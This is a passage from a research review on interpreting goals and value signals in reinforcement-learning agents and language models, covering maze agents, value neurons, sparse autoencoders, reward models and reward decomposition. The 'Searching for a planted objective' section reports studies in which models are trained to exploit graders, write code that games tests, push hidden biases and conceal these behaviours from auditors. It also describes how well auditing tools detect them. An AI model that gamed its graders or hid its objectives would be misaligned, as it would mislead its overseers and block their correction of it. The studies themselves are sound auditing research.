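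A set of exceptions, which the researchers call "streaks", formed a more interesting pattern. In some of these positions, the cheese is one square below the top-left corner and the mouse starts in the top row. In the others, the cheese is one square to the right of the corner and the mouse starts in the leftmost column. The researchers removed these positions from training and counted how many runs reached the third stage.

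| Positions removed | After 5,000 updates | By the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 91.4% |
| Streaks | 18.0% | 67.0% |
| Mirror-image positions at the opposite corner | 37.0% | 89.0% |

The streaks clearly helped the mouse learn to seek cheese, probably because a mouse that drifts into the corner from one of these positions is one step from the cheese. An occasional stray move then earns a reward, which reinforces leaving the corner. The susceptibilities usefully identified these positions before the mouse's behaviour showed that they mattered, but this explanation doesn't require any hidden knowledge in the network.

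At the start of the third stage, the mouse could reach the cheese from anywhere, but the susceptibilities formed two clusters. One contained the positions the second-stage policy had already handled, with the mouse below the cheese, to its right, or both, and the other contained the rest. The researchers suggest that the network was using something like two procedures, an old simple one and a new complex one. As training went on, the clusters moved closer together, and the overall spread of the susceptibilities shrank by a factor of about seven.

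They checked this by intervening on activations. They moved the cheese to the opposite side of the mouse, recorded how the activations changed, and added a growing fraction of that change to the original activations until the mouse no longer headed for the cheese. They first tested agents trained on randomly placed cheese, where no direction has an advantage. In most runs, one or two directions still stood out in the susceptibilities, though which ones varied from run to run. Near the end of the network, these directions needed a larger fraction than the others in 76% of 79 runs. The average difference was small, at 0.076, where a fraction of 1 would replace the original activations completely.

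Other results don't fit the theory of two procedures as well. In agents trained with the cheese in the corner half the time, the directions that the second-stage policy handles well were harder to disrupt even in runs where the susceptibilities didn't single them out. If this difference were left over from the second stage, it should have been smaller in runs that skipped that stage, but it was larger (0.30 at the end of training, compared with 0.18). It also didn't shrink during the third stage as the clusters merged, so the two methods evidently measure different things.

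Still, the main finding matters for testing agents, because two versions of an agent can behave identically and differ inside. Passing the same behavioural tests therefore doesn't guarantee that both will respond alike to further training. But neither paper identifies a goal from the network. The local learning coefficient measures how complex a policy is, and two policies with different goals could be equally complex.

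### The case against measuring goals

All of this research assumes that researchers could find an agent's goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by observing behaviour or by examining a network's internals.

Rajcic and Søgaard criticise a behavioural definition from Matt MacDermott and colleagues, in which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that its behaviour can be predicted by assuming it pursues the goal optimally. They imagine a mouse in a maze without cheese. Every strategy is equally good at getting cheese, so the definition can't distinguish a mouse that is searching from one that wanders at random. The same happens if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They accept that better definitions could deal with such cases.

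They consider another problem much harder. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or relief from hunger. Each description can be made more specific without end, and the mouse's behaviour so far fits many of them. Adding a second mouse makes this harder, because each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do. Methods that can represent this dependence quickly require too much computation as the number of possible decisions grows.

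They argue that looking inside the network doesn't help, for two reasons. The first is *multiple realisability*, meaning that different systems, or different parts of one system, can pursue the same goal through completely different internal states. A probe that detects cheese-seeking in one network may therefore fail in another. The second is that a goal depends partly on the surroundings. In a world where only cheese is yellow, a mouse might find cheese by looking for yellow things. Its goal is cheese only because of that fact about its world, which no one could discover by probing the mouse.

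Rajcic and Søgaard support this with an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks with different data. They then trained linear and nonlinear probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither type of probe did better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in networks, although they acknowledge that the type of probe could explain the result.

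They also cite research on mice by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues (2024), who found neurons that track an animal's progress through a task, whatever the goal. Such an animal can reach a goal without representing it. Rajcic and Søgaard see some value in measurements of goal-directedness, but they think these show how well a chosen model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They recommend observing agents in realistic multi-agent simulations instead.

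### How the objections fare against the maze results

The experiment is the weakest part of the case. The networks were simple classifiers that took no actions, so calling their tasks "goals" is questionable. The probes also read weights, which are much harder to compare between networks than the activations examined in the maze studies. For example, a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another computes 6x whether its weights are 2 and 3 or −2 and −3. A linear probe that reads these weights would receive opposite inputs from two networks that do exactly the same thing. Multiplying the weights together, or running both networks on the same input, would show that they match. A failure to read a task from raw weights therefore doesn't show that the network fails to encode it.

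Multiple realisability is a stronger objection, and the maze network partly supports it. That network had at least 11 channels that tracked the cheese, along with other mechanisms that nobody has found, so one probe probably couldn't detect cheese-seeking in every network. But Mini and colleagues didn't need a universal probe, because they studied only one network. They predicted what would happen if they changed particular activations, and were right more often than their control. Networks can also be more alike than the objection suggests. Five Sokoban networks trained from different starting weights all developed similar planning mechanisms.

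Experiments can partly settle how specific an agent's goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that likes one kind of cheese would go for another. Brown and Young tested their agents on 276 questions of this kind and got fairly consistent results. An agent trained on red crosses measurably tends to pursue other crosses more than other red things, but it has no definite goal of "red crosses" or "crosses". This partly supports the sceptics, because graded preferences describe such an agent better than any single goal does. But the preferences are also regular enough to predict, which is what safety researchers mostly need. The experimenters chose the objects, however, so they would have missed a preference for any feature they never varied.

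The objection about surroundings also still applies. The 11 channels respond to whatever the network treats as cheese, and nothing else in training looked like cheese, so researchers can't tell from the activations whether the mouse is pursuing food, a yellow shape or the end of the episode. They could test some of these possibilities by changing the maze.

Simulation has the same difficulty. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner will pass every simulated test in which the cheese is in the corner, however realistic the maze. The simulation can reveal what the mouse has learned only if someone thinks to test it with the cheese somewhere else.

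## Value signals in language models trained by reinforcement learning

Unlike the maze agents, which learned only from reward, a language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, and reinforcement learning then adjusts it. Researchers have found signals in these models that behave like value estimates. Others have planted objectives in language models to test whether anyone could find them.

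### How a language model counts as a policy

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) defines the state as the text so far, including the question, and the action as the next token. The new state is the old text with that token added. The completed answer earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.

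The transitions here are deterministic, since adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text. All the uncertainty comes from the tokens the model will generate later. The value of an unfinished answer is therefore the probability that the model will complete it correctly. If nine in ten continuations of "3 × 4 =" reach the right answer, the value at that point is 0.9. It will probably fall sharply if the next token is "13".

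Many language models are trained with GRPO, an algorithm that has no critic. It samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a model trained this way contains a value estimate, that estimate can't be left over from training a critic, whereas it could be in agents whose actor and critic share layers.

Why would a policy contain value estimates at all? Xu and colleagues point to an idealised case, in which the best policy satisfies

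log π(a|s) = [Q(s,a) − V(s)] / τ

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a, τ sets how random the choices are, and Q and V include a bonus for randomness. They offer this as motivation and not as a proof. The formula contains only the difference between Q and V, and potential shaping changes both by the same amount. A network could therefore have exactly these action probabilities without computing V.

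### A probe for the chance of success

Xu and colleagues trained a probe to estimate value from the activations in a single layer. The training resembles the way a model-free agent learns values. It shrinks the gap between the probe's estimates after successive tokens, and between the last estimate and the actual reward. (The discount is so close to 1 that it hardly matters.)

They then tested the probe at the hardest point, before the model had written any of its answer. They measured its AUC, the chance that the probe scores a question the model goes on to answer correctly higher than one it goes on to get wrong. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

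To see how many activations the probe needed, they ranked the layer's activations, which they call *neurons*, by the total size of the probe's weights on each, and removed the lowest-ranked first. The AUC stayed about the same until fewer than 1% were left, and they named the remaining ones *value neurons*. In a model with 3,584 neurons per layer, 1% is about 36.

The predictions were only moderately good. Across four models and two sets of questions, the value neurons had an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.60 for a linear probe on the full layer and 0.52 for asking the model how confident it was. Question length alone gave 0.62, and for the smallest model it beat the value neurons on both sets. The 0.67 is also somewhat inflated because it uses the best pruning level in each case. By the end of a finished answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

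**Reinforcement learning probably didn't create the value neurons.** Xu and colleagues ran the same procedure on a base model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and on two models that other teams had trained from it by reinforcement learning. When they kept the top 1% of neurons in each model, the base model shared roughly 16 of its 36 value neurons with each trained model, while random sets would share fewer than one on average. The two trained models shared slightly fewer value neurons with each other than with the base model.

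### Removing the value neurons

To test whether the neurons matter, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time and measured accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. For comparison, they did the same with random neurons, neurons chosen in the same way by a probe for the next token, and neurons chosen by Wanda, a standard method for finding the important parts of a network. The intact model solved 75.2% of the problems.

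| Layer | Value neurons removed | Random | Next-token probe | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 65.8% |

These neurons are clearly important, but it is harder to say whether their function has to do with value. Deleting a critic's output leaves an agent's actions unchanged, and a language model that lost only its forecast of success should still be able to do arithmetic. An accuracy of 1.2% therefore looks more like the result of general damage than of losing a forecast.

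Xu and colleagues' best evidence that the damage was specific to reasoning is that factual recall survived. With the layer 2 neurons removed, accuracy fell by 38.2 percentage points on MATH500 and 40.2 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. On two tests of factual recall, it rose by 3.6 points on one and fell by 3.0 on the other. But this comparison used only layer 2, where the damage was mildest. The answers also probably differ greatly in length, which could make general damage look specific to reasoning. If the removal caused an error that ruined the answer at one token in 1,000, a 500-token solution would avoid such errors 61% of the time, and a 5-token answer 99.5% of the time.

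Xu and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary. They warn that probes trained on different answers might select different neurons, and that the selected neurons may overlap with ones that have unusually large activations, whose removal can greatly affect a network. In layer 2, they also tried removing four kinds of neurons or weights known to be unusually influential. The most damaging of these removals lowered MATH500 accuracy by 9.4 points, so large activations don't seem to explain the whole effect in that layer. They did not run this comparison in the other layers, where removing the selected neurons lowered accuracy more.

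### Neurons that respond to surprises

In animals, dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. Xu and colleagues looked for something similar in language models. They divided each solution into paragraphs, had the model complete the solution several times from the end of each paragraph, and used the share of correct completions as the value at that point. The surprise is the change in this share, so a paragraph that raises it from 3 in 8 to 7 in 8 has a surprise of +0.5.

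They trained a second probe to predict these surprises and pruned it in the same way. Again, a small set of neurons predicted them about as well as the whole layer did, and they called these *dopamine neurons*. In their examples, the activation of neuron 1,517 in layer 5 peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake.

The overall relationship is much weaker than those examples suggest. In one model, the rank correlation between predicted and actual surprises, averaged across layers, was 0.281 for surprises larger than 0.3 and 0.152 for surprises larger than 0.1.

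Xu and colleagues had three models write four versions of each paragraph and keep the one the dopamine probe scored highest. Average accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random and 67.3% for using the model's own estimate of whether each version was right. The probe is therefore useful for judging progress, but this result doesn't show that the model uses the same neurons to choose a token.

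### A forecast of success and a goal

Xu and colleagues use "value" to mean the expected chance of a correct answer, which is closer to confidence than to anything the model is pursuing. In the terms of the first section, it resembles a critic's estimate rather than a goal.

The researchers also chose what the probe would predict. The same procedure might find a few dozen neurons that predict whether the answer will be an even number, but that would not show that the model was trying to produce even numbers.

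The distinction matters most for the failure that OpenAI calls *reward-seeking*, in which a model pursues what its grader rewards instead of what its designers intended. As long as the grader makes no mistakes, such a model could have the same chance of reward at every token as one that tries to solve the problem, so a perfect value probe would give the same readings for both. Xu and colleagues hypothesise that a mismatch between a model's internal estimates and its behaviour might help to reveal that the model has detected that it is being evaluated, but they have not tested this.

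*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, a related ICML 2026 paper, studied models that learned a maze game with emotionally neutral symbols. The researchers extracted one direction in the activations for rewarded paths and another for punished ones, and the two were nearly opposite. When they pushed activations along the "punished" direction in tasks unrelated to the maze, the models refused more, expressed uncertainty and kept going back over their work. The same effects appeared in models that had never played the game, and they largely persisted when supervised training replaced reinforcement learning.

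The paper interprets the direction as an estimate of how well things are going relative to the model's goals, without claiming that the model experiences anything. If this interpretation is right, a reading could indicate that a model is failing, but not what it is failing at.

### Following features through training

Probes find only the concepts researchers choose to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool for finding concepts in activations without choosing them in advance. It relies on the superposition hypothesis, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) describes as the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by storing them as overlapping combinations.

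The autoencoder's encoder turns a list of activations into a much longer list of *features*, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder gives each feature a fixed direction and approximates the original activations by adding up the directions of the active features. Training reduces the error in this approximation. After training, researchers label each feature by reading the text where it is most active.

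Autoencoders are difficult to use for comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning, because two trained separately number their features differently. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, solved this by training one autoencoder on activations from the base model and all the later checkpoints together, then freezing it. A feature number, such as 4,974, then refers to the same direction in every checkpoint. Their main autoencoder had 12,288 features, and 32 could be active at once.

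Researchers tracked the internal features of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, through 600 steps of GRPO on mathematics problems. The model earned a reward only if its answer was correct and inside a required wrapper, such as a pair of answer tags. Only about ten features changed substantially. The largest change in layer 27, near the output, was more than four times the largest in layer 6. Features for arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and the start of a new step became stronger, while those for the people, objects and units in a problem became weaker.

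To find out whether these features affected behaviour, Du and colleagues added the strengthened directions to the base model's activations.

| Share of answers | Base model | Base model with directions added | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and in the wrapper | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Correct in any format | 27.5% | 33.3% | 30.8% |
| In the wrapper, right or wrong | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

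Most of the apparent improvement came from presenting answers in the required form. In one example, the base model correctly reached the answer 7 but got no credit because it left out the tags. Doubling the strength of the push reduced the number of correct answers inside the tags to zero.

Training for 2,000 more steps improved the model's mathematics, raising the share of correct answers in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%. But the base model may already have had much of this ability. Working with a related model, Du and colleagues found 29 problems that the base model got wrong on its first choice and the trained model got right. The base model solved all 29 at least once when they sampled 64 answers to each problem.

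Another set of features seemed to matter for arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model cut its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than a point. But holding the arithmetic features at a high level in the base model recovered only 6 of the roughly 34 points gained in training. These features stayed active as the trained model wrote but faded in the base model. As with the Sokoban network's preference for short routes, an important part of what the model learned seems to depend on how the computation unfolds over time.

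A change in behaviour can be easy to miss when it appears only on the training problems. In one heavily trained model, the average answer to those problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9, because the model learned to give a bare answer, which still earned the reward. On new problems it wrote solutions of normal length.

The study could have missed changes because its autoencoder left more than half of the variation in the activations unexplained, and because its main measurements came from the last token of the question, before the answer began. Formatting features also became stronger in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but the tests of cause and effect were inconclusive there. The named features describe what the model writes and do not represent goals. A model whose goal is correct answers needs the wrapper as much as one whose goal is reward.

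### Features that separate good answers from bad ones

Researchers can also look for what reward has taught a model by searching for features that distinguish highly rewarded answers from poorly rewarded ones. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on the activations that 1,000 answers of each kind produced in Llama-3.1-8B, and picked out the features that best separated the two groups.

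The groups looked distinct on the selected features, which scored 0.79 on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (perfect separation). All 16,384 features together scored 0.005, so most of the high score came from picking the features that separated the groups and then measuring how well those same features separated them.

The researchers then looked for simpler explanations. Of the high-reward answers, 99% contained a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. A classifier that used only the answer's length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether there was a box reached an average AUC of 0.70, although this varied a lot between tests. Another, which used the words in the text but no activations, reached 0.75 on answers it hadn't seen. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that their features mostly track whether the solution was complete rather than how good the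 reasoning was. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text found no features that separated high-reward from low-reward answers.

### What reward models encode

For tasks without a checkable answer, developers often train a *reward model* to supply the reward. This is usually a language model that outputs a single score instead of a next token. The reward model learns from pairs of responses where people preferred one to the other, as *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) explains. The standard formula converts the difference between the two scores into the probability that people will prefer the first response, which is 73% for scores of 2 and 1.

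These probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to one question changes none of them. A score therefore has no absolute meaning. Rewards inferred from behaviour have the same kind of ambiguity.

A reward model is easier to inspect than a policy in one respect. Researchers know that its output is the reward, so they can look for the features that raise it. The same paper builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model for this purpose. *SAFER* (2025) ran preferred and rejected responses through an existing reward model to find features associated with safety, then tested those features by using them to corrupt or clean up the preference data.

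Studies so far suggest that reward models learn fairly shallow rules of thumb rather than a deep understanding of human values, according to Naseem's survey. Naseem also reports that training on human preferences mainly changes the style of a model's responses and how they begin, and leaves most of its knowledge and reasoning unchanged. Du and colleagues found something similar for mathematics. Even if we understood a reward model perfectly, we would know only what training rewarded, and a policy's goal can be far from that, as it was for the CoinRun agent.

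### Searching for a planted objective

In an *auditing game*, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective, and other teams try to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had learned to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and they trained it further to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique in which investigators have the model write the user's next message, which may expose things it has learned to hide when answering as the assistant.

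A game like this can't be repeated once the teams know the answer, and testing one model shows little about which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another writes code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from 40,000 invented documents describing it.

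Many of the models admitted their behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them to keep it secret, using a weaker or a stronger method. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a summary of the work that models trained on documents confessed in about 51% of tests before this secrecy training and in about 2% after the stronger method.

The investigator was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. Three of the tools were *scaffolded*, meaning another language model wrote many varied prompts and ran them all.

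| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion (the target continues raw text, with no chat format) | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling (the target writes the user's message) | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling (the investigator writes the start of the target's reply) | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

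The three best tools work without access to activations. The five tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but the investigator did slightly worse with them on models with the stronger secrecy training.

Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the investigator found this in only 1 of 16 attempts when it chatted with the model. It succeeded in 8 attempts when given a list of active features, several of which concerned regulation and government, and in 15 when it used scaffolded text completion. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

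Sheshadri and colleagues call this a *tool-to-agent gap*, because a tool can produce the right evidence without leading the investigator to the right conclusion. Honesty steering instead made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them. A more capable investigator might make better use of the same tools.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* instead compares the suspect model with the one it was trained from. One of its methods keeps only the main direction in which the weights changed, since the effects of fine-tuning appear to be concentrated there. Sheshadri and colleagues raise the same point as a limitation of their own models, because a narrowly planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that develops gradually during ordinary training.

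The results for text completion suggest another reason for caution. Text completion did best on the models trained on documents, finding the behaviour in 86.6% of attempts when the secrecy training was weak. Those models had been trained on thousands of pages describing their own behaviour, and may simply reproduce them when continuing raw text. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger secrecy training, no tool beat ordinary chatting by more than 2.1 points. If a model learned a goal from reward alone, its training data would contain no written description of that goal.

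## Agents built from named reward parts, options and subgoals

With the methods described so far, researchers look for something readable inside an agent that has already been trained. Designers can instead build in labels before training, by splitting the reward into named parts with a separate value for each, or by splitting the policy into named sub-policies. Observers can read these labels, but the labels reveal less about the agent's goals than they seem to.

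### One value function for each part of the reward

Programmers often write a reward as a sum of parts. A delivery robot, for example, might gain points for delivering parcels and lose points for collisions, battery use and disturbing people. Ordinary training adds the parts together at every step, so a Q-value shows how good an action is without showing which parts make it good or bad.

*Reward decomposition* keeps the parts separate. For each named part c, the agent learns a function Q_c that forecasts only future reward of that kind. It then picks the action with the highest total:

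Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

Researchers first used this to speed up learning. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, turned it into a way of explaining choices, by subtracting one action's values from another's part by part. Suppose the robot can take a busy corridor or a longer detour:

| Part | Corridor | Detour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
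| Delivery | 9.0 | 8.4 | −0.6 |
| Collisions | −3.0 | −0.5 | +2.5 |
| Battery | −1.0 | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| Disturbance | −0.9 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| Total | 4.1 | 5.7 | +1.6 |

The totals show only that the robot prefers the detour, but the differences show that it does so mainly to avoid collisions, even though it will deliver later and have less battery charge left.

Some rewards have more than ten parts, which makes the list of differences long. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a *minimal sufficient explanation* as the shortest list of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. The detour's disadvantages total 1.4, and the collision advantage alone outweighs them, so the explanation lists only that advantage.

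With an ordinary network, researchers who decode a fact still have to show that the agent uses it. Here they don't, because the agent chooses by adding up the same numbers that the observer reads. If collisions counted for less than 36% of what they do now, the total would favour the corridor. (This holds the robot's later choices fixed. Retraining with a smaller penalty would change those too.)

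However, a label describes the reward that a value function was trained to forecast, which may differ from what the network responds to. If the CoinRun agent had had a separate value function for coins, its value would probably still have peaked at the end wall. The parts are also less directly linked to behaviour in actor-critic agents, because they explain the critic's forecasts, but the actor picks the actions. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, extends decomposition to many of these agents to help designers.

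Someone also has to name the parts of the reward. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model does this by rewriting a reward function's code to return several named numbers instead of one.

### Training the parts together

An older training method called HRA updates each value function as if its part of the reward were the whole reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that this can produce an arbitrarily bad policy, however long training lasts.

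In a test on a small grid containing gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster, the HRA agent stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. Suppose the treasure is worth 15, the discount is 0.99, and going back for the gold is worth 9. Stepping up to the treasure ends the episode, so its total is 15. After a step into the wall, both rewards are still available, so the treasure function gives 0.99 × 15 = 14.85, the gold function gives about 9, and the total is nearly 24. The agent therefore walks into the wall, faces the same totals again, and never collects anything. The gold function's value would be correct for an agent that pursued only gold.

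Juozapaitis and colleagues fix this by finding the next action with the highest *total* value and updating every part using that action. They prove that, when the values are stored in a table, this converges to the best policy and to the correct value for each part. Decomposing the reward therefore doesn't have to make the agent perform worse. In the grid, a neural version of the method learned values close to the true ones, while HRA's values stayed far from them.

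The separate values also exposed problems that a single total would have hidden. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a rocket, some value functions for penalties forecast large positive values, though penalties can only be negative. The researchers traced this to the optimiser, whose small early errors had grown during training.

They were also surprised to find that the rocket's choices depended almost entirely on the extra rewards for guiding it, such as those for slowing down and approaching the pad, and hardly at all on the rewards for landing and crashing. Exact potential shaping would cancel out of these comparisons, so either the guiding rewards did not have that form or the learned values were inaccurate. A designer would want to know in either case.

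### Whether reward bars help people

Researchers usually show people the parts as a bar chart. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested such charts on 124 people with no AI training. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent had to attack one of four areas of the map, and participants predicted the target before seeing what it did. One group saw nothing more, while the others also saw saliency maps, reward bars, or both. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions.

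People who saw reward bars, with or without maps, wrote higher-scoring descriptions than those who didn't (p = 0.012), although only the group with both kinds of explanation clearly outscored the group with none. Eight people, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent was too pessimistic about harming its own side. This was a real flaw that arose because the training method included the agent's random exploratory moves in its forecasts, and some of those moves hit allies.

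**The bars did not reliably help people predict the agent.** Accuracy varied greatly between decisions, and no group improved over the session. When the agent made a counterintuitive choice, no group did better than guessing. At three other decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. Some people with both explanations tried to use all the information, while people with none used simple rules, such as "attack the weakest enemy", that happened to work.

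Later studies have mostly asked people what an agent prioritises instead of what it will do next. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran one study with 127 people and a driving simulator, and another with 159 people and Pacman. Reward bars improved the answers in both, though they didn't make people more confident. The researchers acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. Someone asked whether an agent cares more about speed or changing lanes can compare the bars labelled with those names.

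Even so, people who saw the bars often failed to identify an agent's priorities. One driving agent earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw bars for ordinary moments of its driving identified its priorities 44% of the time, compared with 18% for people who saw only clips. When the researchers chose moments where the agent's decision mattered most, the figures were 55% with bars and 26% without. The agents were also trained with HRA, so their bars may not have matched the rewards they went on to collect. Performance did not drop in a check in the driving simulator.

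*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) added videos of what would have happened if the agent had taken its second-best action. The table shows the share of correct answers about what driving agents preferred.

| Explanation | 115 people, one explanation each | 49 people, all three explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clips only | 0.31 | not tested |
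| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Videos of the alternative | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Bars and videos of the alternative | 0.64 | 0.63 |

People's preferences are evidently a poor guide to which explanations help them. The combination worked best in both studies, but 26 of the 49 people who could compare all three explanations ranked it last. One of them found it too confusing.

A harder test is to ask people which goal an agent is pursuing. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Ms. Pacman agents to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life quickly. They then asked 100 people to match agents to these goals. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

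People who saw forecasts of the agent's reward over the next 40 steps answered correctly 34.9% of the time. Most of that advantage came from the agent that tried to lose a life, which people identified in 50.5% of cases, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards. The forecasts split the reward by time, not by named part, so they don't directly test reward bars. People who saw saliency maps were right 22.5% of the time. People did best, at 53.0%, with a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training. They were generally overconfident, and how well they thought they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy.

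### What options and subgoals make readable

Reward bars explain one choice at a time, while *hierarchical* reinforcement learning organises longer stretches of behaviour, most often as reusable sub-policies called *options*. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) defines an option by the states where it can start, the policy it follows, and the probability that it stops in each state. A higher-level policy picks an option, the agent usually follows it until it stops, and then the higher-level policy picks again.

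For a robot in a building, the options might be "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor". An observer who knows which option is active knows roughly what the robot is doing, which is hard to work out from the forces on its joints. The option's stopping condition shows when the robot will make its next high-level decision. If the higher level sets a subgoal, such as a particular staircase, the observer also knows in advance where the robot should end up.

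Each option's policy is usually still a neural network, with the same problems as any other. An option rewarded for reaching the stairs, in buildings where they were always at the end of the corridor, may have learned to go to the end of the corridor instead. In a building where the stairs are partway along, the robot could then walk past them while the display still read "reach the stairs".

Options that an agent discovers often have no names. Many methods identify each option by a number or a vector, and some require only that a classifier can tell the options apart by the behaviour they produce. "Option 7" might mean "drift left unless there is a wall nearby", but someone would have to study it to find out. A learned subgoal can also be a list of activations that doesn't correspond to any place or object a person would recognise.

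Hierarchical methods weren't originally meant for explanation. Saulières counts 20 hierarchical designs whose policies people can read directly, but only 12 of them focus on interpretability. One, by Finn Rietz and colleagues, combines subgoals with reward decomposition, so it can explain both the overall plan and single actions.

*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hierarchy shows which skill is active but not why the agent selected it. It also warns that options an agent discovers on its own tend to overlap, or to collapse until the agent uses only one. The paper's design, NEXUS, gives each skill its own named reward and uses readable rules to choose between skills. A language model helps write the rewards and rules, using the game's manual. The skills remain neural networks, because rules for every low-level action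 quickly become too complicated to read.

In the submarine game Seaquest, a rule might make the agent surface when its oxygen is low. The strictest version of NEXUS lets only one rule apply at a time, so an observer can trace the active skill to a single condition. Another version lets several rules apply at once, for example when oxygen is low and an enemy is close, and a learned Q-function picks between their skills. This version handles conflicts better, but the observer again can't see the reason for the final choice.

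Emunds and colleagues measured how well agents carried out each named skill. In Seaquest, ordinary agents mostly shot enemies, while NEXUS agents performed the intended skills more evenly. The researchers also report that NEXUS is competitive with ordinary deep reinforcement learning on game performance. The skill results show that the named rewards produced distinct behaviours, but not that people understood the agent better. The agents received lists of objects instead of images, which made the rules much easier to write.

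### When each part is best but the whole is not

Suppose an agent starts in a room with two doors. The near door is 2 steps from the agent and 8 steps from the goal. The far door is 4 steps from the agent and 3 steps from the goal. If the option "leave the room" has learned to get out as quickly as possible, the agent uses the near door and reaches the goal in 2 + 8 = 10 steps. Going through the far door would take 4 + 3 = 7.

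Each part of the 10-step route is best for its own task. Thomas Dietterich, around 2000, called such a policy *recursively optimal*. The 7-step route is *hierarchically optimal*, meaning the best that the hierarchy allows. The HRA agent under the treasure failed for a similar reason, since each of its value functions was right for an agent pursuing one reward alone.

A hierarchy can also exclude the best policy. Suppose the shortest route to the goal is a ladder in the room, which takes 5 steps, but the agent has to leave by a door before it can start another option. The best route within the hierarchy then takes 7 steps, and the route whose parts are each best alone takes 10. Klissarov and colleagues give a more practical example, in which a robot's ready-made skill for opening doors fails on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. Letting the higher level choose single actions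 as well as options removes this limit, but the higher level then has more to learn.

A designer could fix the choice of door by penalizing the exit option for the steps that remain to the goal, 8 from the near door and 3 from the far one. The total would then be 10 for the near door and 7 for the far one, so the option would correctly choose the far door. But it would have to learn again whenever the goal moved, and an observer would need to know where the goal was to predict which door the agent would use. Alternatively, the designer could provide a separate option for each door. The options' names would be more informative, and the higher level could learn which to use, but the list of options would be longer.

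### The cost of committing to a subtask

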